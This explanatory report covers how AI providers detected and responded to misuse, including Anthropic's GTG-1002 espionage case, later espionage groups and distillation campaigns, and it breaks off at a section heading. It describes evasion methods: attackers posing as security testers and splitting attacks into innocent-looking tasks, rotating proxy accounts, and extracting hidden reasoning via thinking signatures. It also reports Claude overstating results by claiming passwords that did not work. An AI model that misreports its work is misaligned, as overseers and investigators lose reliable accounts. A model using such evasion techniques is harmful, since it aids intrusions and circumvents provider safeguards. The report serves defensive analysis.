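Single requests from GTG-1002 contained little that Anthropic's classifiers could detect as misuse. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Their software split each attack into small jobs that each looked like routine technical work, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

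Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 that the group also spread its activity over many accounts and hid its connections behind a network it controlled. Anthropic had several systems looking for suspicious activity, including classifiers and YARA rules, which search data for known patterns. One of them raised an alarm in mid-September 2025, and people began investigating immediately. Graham didn't say which system, but according to Anthropic's report, the attack was detected because it was sustained.

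At the peak of its activity, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. No person could work that fast, but an honest programmer's AI agents might, so speed alone wouldn't have proved misuse.

AI providers sometimes first learn of misuse from outsiders. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip also helped confirm who was involved, which Anthropic might have struggled to do from its own records.

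### Ten days of investigation

Anthropic spent the ten days after the alarm working out how far the operation went. It found that GTG-1002 had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The investigators used Claude to help analyse the data, but they couldn't trust everything in the logs because Claude had often overstated its results during the attacks. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Counting every success recorded in the logs would have overstated the number of victims.

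Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. Claude typically took one to four hours to find a flaw and prepare to exploit it, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the next step.

The 80% to 90% figure covers only tactical work, so it appears to leave out the work people did to build the software that ran the attacks. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this software was the hardest part. Klein also thought the operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten, which is a better indication of what the group gained from using Claude.

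### Attribution

Anthropic says with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Graham cited technical evidence from the network that hid the group's connections, and said the targets matched those of earlier Chinese state operations. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for national holidays. Klein added that they mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

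The working hours are fairly weak evidence on their own, because China shares its time zone with several other places and a careful group could imitate a schedule. A break on a Chinese holiday narrows the possibilities somewhat. The technical evidence is probably the strongest, but Anthropic hasn't published it, and Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't reveal. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attackers and their methods, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

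Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something private. Saade suspected they wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that they chose Claude because it was especially good at coding and working as an agent. Both explanations assume the attribution is right and add little evidence for it.

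AI has also made an attack's sophistication less useful for identifying who is responsible. Investigators used to suspect a government when an attack required many skilled people, but in September 2026 Anthropic said that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign. The hacktivist who used stolen keys, for instance, ran a large campaign alone.

### Bans, warnings and better detectors

Anthropic banned accounts as it found them during the ten days. Banning the first suspicious account may alert the rest of the group, but waiting to find every account lets the attacks continue. Anthropic seems to have accepted the risk of alerting the group.

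During the same period, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It also took steps to share technical details with partners, including other leading AI developers with which it has threat-sharing agreements. It doesn't name the authorities or say when it told each organisation, so a victim could have heard within hours of the discovery or more than a week later. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November, about two months after it first suspected misuse.

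The victims still needed these warnings after the bans. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had given other teams its access to the victims' systems once the first break-ins had served their purpose. Those teams could keep stealing data without Claude until the victims found them.

Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also worked on ways to investigate operations spread across many accounts. It hasn't published results showing how much sooner it would have caught GTG-1002 with these changes.

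### Two espionage cases from 2026

The September 2026 report covers two more espionage groups. The first, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator, a Russian speaker, used the name "JackPoterz".

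Anthropic doesn't say when GTG-20006 first misused Claude or when it banned the group's accounts, but Microsoft (2026) provides part of a timeline. Microsoft, which tracks the group as Storm-2945, says the group had used AI in its operations since February 2026. In early May the group began tampering with Wi-Fi networks at hotels and similar venues to steal guests' logins and infect their devices. The attacks were still going on when Microsoft published its findings on 31 July.

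If the group used Claude from the beginning, it may have had access for months. But Microsoft doesn't say which models the group used, and it thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the group may have started with a different provider.

Before Anthropic stopped it, the group copied mail from at least eight organisations and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

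GTG-20006 also used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rewrite the malware until they didn't. An AI provider can see this repeated rewriting, whereas a security company normally sees only the finished program. The rewriting ought to be a useful warning sign, though authorised security testers sometimes do similar work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the group this way.

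The second group, GTG-10007, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic believes the group's Chinese-speaking operators lived in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. These details are much more specific than anything Anthropic published about the people behind GTG-1002, but they don't establish who directed the work. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says that some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, though students hoping to impress an employer might have collected the same material.

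GTG-10007 stole student data from an education company, got into a retailer's systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also had Claude search security products for unknown flaws, and some of this work continued while its operators were away. One automated process produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a single month, so the group probably had access for at least that long. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related ones.

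The group had also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions from one session to the next. If it kept copies on its own machines, it could have resumed the work with another model after the ban.

| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | Roughly 30 | More than 20 | Roughly 50 |
| First misuse | First confirmed attack within two weeks before detection | No date from Anthropic; Microsoft saw AI-aided operations from February 2026 | No date |
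| Detection | Mid-September 2025 | No date | No date |
| Bans | Over the next ten days | By August 2026 | By August 2026 |

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and new, not as typical misuse. A broader study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, recording 13,873 actions in all.

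Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% of 832 banned accounts used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. The fuller study gives the same number of accounts, 560, specifically for malware development. The percentage applies only to these banned accounts, not to Claude users or cyberattacks in general.

The study doesn't even give the share of malware developers among all the accounts Anthropic banned for hacking. It covers only the 832 for which the researchers had enough detail to identify the methods used. Suppose Anthropic had banned 2,000 accounts, half of which had developed malware. If it had enough detail on 560 of the malware accounts but only 272 of the others, the study would contain 832 accounts and report a share of 67%, even though the true share was 50%. These totals are invented, but such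 a bias is plausible, because a long programming session may leave more evidence than a few questions about phishing.

To work out how common misuse is, a researcher would also need the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many abusive ones Anthropic missed, but the study gives neither. It is also unclear how many people the 832 accounts represent, since the study refers to accounts and actors almost interchangeably even though GTG-1002 alone used many accounts.

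The study also reports that the share of actors with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores combine the actor's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. Claude graded the actors' technical skill. When the researchers removed that grade, the six highest-scoring actors stayed in the same order, but the other parts of the score also rely on Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

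The study is more useful for showing what a detector should look for. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the catalogued methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. Its skill was in getting Claude to carry out one method after another with little supervision. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect these long automated sequences, which ATT&CK has no category for yet.

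### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. Only Anthropic has the full logs of how the group used Claude, and it hasn't named any of the victims. It also sees only what the group did with Claude, so it can't reliably say what the attackers did with other tools.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the story. A dramatic attack suggests that its model is powerful and its investigators are alert, and in the November report Anthropic urges security teams to use AI, which it sells, for defense. But the disclosure wasn't simply good publicity, because it led to awkward questions in Congress.

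Anthropic originally wrote in its shorter summary of the same title (2025) that the attackers made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The SANS Institute, which trains security workers, still used the wrong figure when discussing the December hearing. This error shows the difficulty of relying on a single source, since nobody without the logs could have worked out the right figure.

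Security researchers particularly objected that the November report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that others can use to recognise an attacker. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that these might include the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. An organisation that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same group attacked it. Without these traces, organisations that Anthropic hadn't notified couldn't check whether they were victims.

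The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often people had stepped in and which tasks AI had really accelerated. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and didn't want to make them public. This helped those organisations, but small companies outside the group didn't receive the indicators.

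Anthropic responded to much of this criticism in September 2026 by publishing indicators for several cases, including GTG-20006. Defenders can search their records for these indicators without relying on Anthropic's account. The report has no comparable list for GTG-10007, so that case is harder to check.

Indicators are less useful against a group that keeps rewriting its malware. A company that searches for an old version of GTG-20006's malware may find a past break-in but miss a current one. Indicators also can't show how much of the work Claude did, because a server address is the same whether a person or a model set it up.

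Microsoft offers a second account of GTG-20006, based on its own observations of the attacks. It describes malware that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc". Microsoft also concluded that the group was part of Midnight Blizzard, citing similarities in methods and targets. The two companies worked together, so their conclusions aren't fully independent, but the two accounts together are much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. The security company ReliaQuest also reported part of the hotel campaign a week before Microsoft did.

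### Harm before the ban

A ban can come too late even if the provider's report of events is completely accurate. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm, then took another ten days to find and ban the group's accounts. Some may therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks after that attack. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude took two to six hours to get in and copy the contents.

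CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* reports that lawmakers pressed Graham on why detection had taken two weeks. Graham answered that the group had put considerable resources into evading the safeguards. The SANS Institute considered two weeks fast for such a difficult case, but pointed out that the attackers had continuous access during that time.

Representative Seth Magaziner thought a request for help finding vulnerabilities should raise a flag immediately. Such a rule would have flagged GTG-1002, but it would also flag every defender who makes the same request.

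By June 2026, Anthropic had added live checks to its most capable models to block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or large-scale data theft. It sends defenders with riskier but legitimate work to its verification programme. These measures are a better answer to Magaziner than faster bans would be, though GTG-1002's method of splitting up the work might still get past the checks.

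In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have the strongest safeguards. This is encouraging, but the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped by August, and Fable 5 had been available to the public only since June, with an interruption of more than two weeks. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

### How OpenAI reports its cases

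OpenAI organises its reports more consistently. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes who was behind each operation, how they behaved, what they asked the model to produce, and what effect they had. In one case, scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI says its main source is what the scammers typed and that it can't independently verify the claims. For another scam, it could cite a public warning from the FBI.

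OpenAI's attributions are often cautious as well. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that "likely originated in China". The users wrote in the simplified characters common on the mainland and connected through VPNs. One group also used terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI says it couldn't establish exactly which institution they belonged to.

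The report includes screenshots of posts the groups made on X, so readers can compare OpenAI's claims with public material. OpenAI puts the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads, because it stayed on one platform and attracted little attention. Anthropic uses the same scale for its own influence cases. Neither company can do this as easily for espionage, because the evidence is usually inside a victim's network and the victim may not want the breach known.

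OpenAI doesn't say when it detected or banned these accounts, so readers can't tell how long the misuse lasted. Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 is better in this respect, though its September report also omits these dates.

OpenAI's February report also shows how little a provider can do once a user turns to other tools. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

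## Copying models through thousands of accounts

A company can copy a model by asking it for ordinary help, such as analysing data or fixing a program, and training its own model on the answers. Unlike a hacker, who eventually has to ask the model for something suspicious, the company can do this without sending any single request that the provider has reason to refuse. To detect the copying, the provider has to compare requests from thousands of accounts that seem unrelated.

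### How distillation works and who may do it

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to one model, the teacher, and saves its answers. The developer then adjusts the weights of another model, the student, until it answers the same prompts similarly. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The developer chooses which skills to copy by choosing the prompts, and does not need the teacher's weights.

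*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes other ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can write practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts at a task. Distillers especially want the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer, because the student can learn from it how to reach the answer.

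Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and OpenAI and Google both offer customers tools for authorised distillation. The Allen Institute for AI used the technique to develop its open model Olmo 3.

Providers forbid competitors to distill their models without permission, partly because distillation saves a rival much of the cost of research and partly for safety. A distilled model can learn the original's skills without its safeguards, and Anthropic reports that it can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either.

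### The campaigns

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts, which they thought might belong to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns, some of them much larger.

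| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
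| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns, so the table can't show how fast the activity grew.

Some of the September cases involved the companies' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed users the replies as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. It then saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with selected users of programming tools. Some of these requests contained passwords and confidential company documents, which the customers probably didn't know they were sending to Anthropic.

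Other companies could get Claude's responses without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax set it up to collect users' conversations.

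Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign against Google's Gemini models, in which attackers used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and doesn't single out China.

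OpenAI's case best shows how little each account may do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four per user. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

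### How providers link accounts

A new account that sends four prompts has hardly any history to score, so the provider has to look for traits that accounts share.

Providers can link accounts through payment details, network addresses and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, apparently to spread the work evenly and avoid attention. Anthropic says it used metadata to identify specific DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it doesn't say which details identified them.

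Timing can also help identify who is behind the accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared the activity with MiniMax's published product plans.

The prompts often follow a template. Anthropic gives an example that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers write prompts like that, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain as honest use.

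In a hypothetical example, a provider has a million accounts, and a distiller controls 100 of them. Each of those 100 accounts sends 40 requests a day, which is normal for an office worker. Together they send 120,000 requests in a month, about as many as in the campaign Google found.

The provider checks three features. One account in 200 pays with a certain brand of virtual card, one in 100 connects through a certain hosting company, and one in 50 starts work in the same ten minutes each day. None of these is suspicious, since thousands of customers share each one. If the features are independent, the number of accounts expected to have all three is

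1,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1

The provider finds 101 accounts with the same rare combination of features. Most customers have some rare combination, so the provider wouldn't worry about one such account, or even three or four, but chance can't plausibly explain a hundred.

Accounts can also be connected for innocent reasons. A hundred students on a university course could share a payment method and a network, start using the service when the class starts, and paste in the same instructions from a worksheet. The provider could compare the accounts' questions. Students will mostly ask the same twenty, while a distiller usually gains more from thousands of different questions written to one pattern.

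A careful distiller can also remove the links between accounts by using different payment cards, home internet connections and random start times. CNAS notes that intermediaries can disguise the source, location and timing of requests, but the prompt still has to reach the model. When Moonshot relays its customers' real questions, most of the prompt is genuine too, so the provider has to look for whatever the distiller added. Alibaba, for example, added a fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer.

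### Why new accounts replace banned ones

Most of these companies reached Claude through resellers known as proxy services. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that this happened within hours.

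The services plan for account bans. CNAS found that one Chinese reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. Its operators can buy credentials in bulk, and free software divides requests among the accounts that still work. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

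Bans alone may not deter a large company, as a rough calculation shows. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 690 exchanges each. At an assumed price of $5 per replacement account, bans would add less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. If stricter sign-up checks raised the price to $50, bans would add about 7 cents, and also banning accounts ten times sooner would raise that to about 70 cents. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would require about $12 million in accounts. That would stop a small startup, but a large company might still pay it, since CNAS puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

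Providers therefore try to remove whole networks at once. Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation before it acts, so that it can ban more of them together. This probably lets some accounts run longer while investigators look for the rest. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, also describes investigations of coordinated campaigns. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on that statement, says OpenAI bans entire account networks and aims to make distillers collect less material, more slowly and at higher cost.

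OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, with a sharp rise over the summer, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). These numbers reflect OpenAI's effort but don't measure how much copying it prevented, because a network that replaces every banned account also raises the count.

### Sign-up checks and regional restrictions

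After its February findings, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Anthropic can also require proof of identity from an existing customer when its systems detect signs of resale or a connection from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers an identity check, but a distiller can use an account until something triggers one.

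A proxy service can get around identity checks by using false documents or API keys stolen from companies that have already passed them. Either costs more than a disposable email address, so the checks still make each replacement account more expensive.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so if it can show that an account belongs to a Chinese company, it can close the account without having to prove distillation. But companies can easily evade the rule by using internet addresses in other countries, and most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

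The restriction also sends many honest customers to proxy services. Developers in China who want help with code have to use an intermediary, and CNAS reports that one Claude reseller had completed over 50,000 transactions. These developers' payments keep the services running, and their everyday requests hide the distillers' traffic. Opening sales to China would shrink the market for proxies, but it would also give the companies Anthropic accuses easier access to its models.

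### Protecting the model's reasoning

Providers can also make the answers less useful for training copies. OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the full version. In an internal OpenAI study, student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries.

The model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues, so Anthropic's API gives the customer's program a "thinking signature", a reference to that reasoning that the program returns with its next request. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text of the reasoning. The operators in OpenAI's July case similarly copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain language, so they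 never had to break the encryption.

OpenAI fixed the bug that allowed this. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that the API now ties the reasoning to the messages before it and discards the reasoning if anyone edits those messages. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a similar restriction for new API accounts.

In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These rates are averages, and someone determined to copy a model will look for techniques that work more often. One company tried over 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

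O'Shei, a developer, objects that honest customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents. An agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, so hiding it may let a faulty process run for longer. Summaries help, but a customer can't check what they leave out. A provider could reduce this problem by giving full reasoning to verified customers, though it would have to trust them not to sell it.

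Distillers can also switch to a model with weaker protection. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

### The dispute over the allegations

China's government rejects the accusations. The commerce ministry called them groundless after eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* and other outlets reported a US government advisory in September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures.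 Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as smears.

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. But American companies that distil openly published Chinese models don't need thousands of false accounts to access them. The statement Xinhua carried didn't address the accounts. Moonshot didn't respond to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

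As with GTG-1002, outsiders can't check much of the evidence. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but gave Johnson no supporting evidence, citing security. It also said it didn't know whether all the activity was connected, so the 15,000 accounts shouldn't all be attributed to Moonshot. Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail and says industry partners confirmed some of its findings, but it hasn't published the underlying records.

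The accusers also have their own interests. They compete with these companies, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Some people see rapid Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Counting exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much the student models learned from them.

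CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that the copied material was orders of magnitude larger than R1's fine-tuning data, even when divided among the three companies.

That comparison is misleading for DeepSeek, which had only about 1% of the exchanges. If they were of average length, DeepSeek collected roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it used for R1, whereas an equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times the R1 figure. MiniMax would have collected 118 billion to 314 billion tokens, so the argument is much stronger for MiniMax. It is also stronger for DeepSeek's activity in July, when there were about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as in its whole earlier campaign.

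It is uncertain how much even a large volume of copied data improves a model. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, which nobody outside the companies has the means to do. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but their developers may have put more work into programming. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't spend so much on distillation if it didn't help. This is good evidence that they expect to gain from it, though the gain could be modest. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

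The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* mocks the two companies for complaining about data theft, and authors and publishers have sued both over the text used to train their models. The providers' legal position is uncertain. LawAI, a research institute, doubts that ordinary answers qualify as trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get them. It thinks the providers' best argument is that coordinated proxy accounts let a distiller learn more than a normal customer could. The case would be stronger for hidden reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies they accuse took in the summer.

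### Honest customers who look like distillers

Many legitimate businesses send large numbers of similar prompts. If the insurance firm gives each of its thousand brokers a separate account and the same template for summarising claims, the brokers will all start work at nine and send nearly identical instructions for one narrow task. A research group that uses Claude to grade thousands of essays against a checklist would also resemble a company that uses Claude to grade a student model.

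Anthropic says it blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign, but it doesn't report how often it is wrong. Banning a whole network of accounts increases the damage from a mistake. If the provider wrongly links the brokers to a proxy service, it may cut off all thousand at once, whereas checking accounts individually might have flagged only a few. An identity check is a gentler first step, and the insurance firm could pass it easily.

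Google can also respond by changing Gemini's output to make it less useful for training a student model. A distiller may not notice and may waste money on poor data. But a customer whom Google mistakes for a distiller could unknowingly rely on a worse answer.

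## What providers tell the authorities, and what comes back

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, telling AI companies how Chinese developers were copying their models and what to do about it. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad). The agencies say the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

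Agencies depend on providers for part of what they know about misuse. Providers mostly decide for themselves what to share, because few laws require them to report a customer's crimes.

### The evidence in the advisory

The agencies list the models each company allegedly copied from and the skills it wanted. They say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and StepFun copied coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code for its own programming and tried to trick the tool into identifying as a MiniMax product. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

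The agencies present these as findings without providing the records behind them, and some details can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, while DeepSeek had released R1 in January. DeepSeek updated V3 later in 2025, which could explain the training claim but not the dates. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These errors are a reason not to rely on any single entry, though they don't refute the main allegation.

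SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies only infer that the Chinese government knew of the copying and offer no direct evidence that the government coordinated it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further than the agencies did by saying that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice.

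Some of the advisory's evidence also came from the providers. The agencies cite industry reports of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model. Anthropic had published similar findings in February, so the advisory doesn't independently confirm them.

### What an agency can add

An agency can compare what happens at several providers. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies' software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. If Anthropic blocks a group of accounts and the requests stop, the block seems to have worked, even if similar requests reach OpenAI an hour later. OpenAI would see only some busy new accounts. An agency with information from both companies could tell that the campaign had moved.

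Agencies may also know what happens inside the companies. The advisory describes systems that check whether a provider has tampered with its answers, and SecureWorld notes that StepFun allegedly spread work across a pool of employees' accounts. A provider could guess some of this from its traffic, but intelligence agencies have other sources, which the advisory doesn't identify in its account of each company.

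Governments can also impose penalties that a provider can't. KEYT, an American broadcaster, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American AI. An account ban does little harm to a large company, while sanctions could cut it off from banks and suppliers.

Agencies also reach many more organisations. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, passed the advisory on to its members. Its analyst noted that the recommended measures were meant for AI developers, but thought the warning was still relevant to utilities adopting AI.

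The government had promised this kind of help in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give American AI companies intelligence about distillation campaigns, including the tactics used. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI developers. The September advisory made some of the promised information public. Outsiders can't tell how much more the companies received privately.

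### What the agencies want providers to do

The agencies recommend that providers look for abnormal accounts, alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share information with other model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators (companies that sell access to many developers' models through one account).

A provider can look for abnormal accounts by comparing what each one pays with how much it uses. One person on a monthly plan usually leaves much of the allowance unused, especially at night. A plan that a whole team shares through software may stay near its limit all day. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that reach maximum use immediately, since most new customers increase their use gradually.

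Altering the answers is more controversial. SecureWorld says providers could reduce the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, or give a different but still correct line of reasoning. They wouldn't tell the account holder, who could switch to another account if warned. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about these changes, but providers have to recognise them first. SecureWorld also says honest high-volume customers may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

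Sharing information across companies would need the most new organisation. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't say who should run the exchange or what legal protection its members would have.

### Sharing indicators and warning victims

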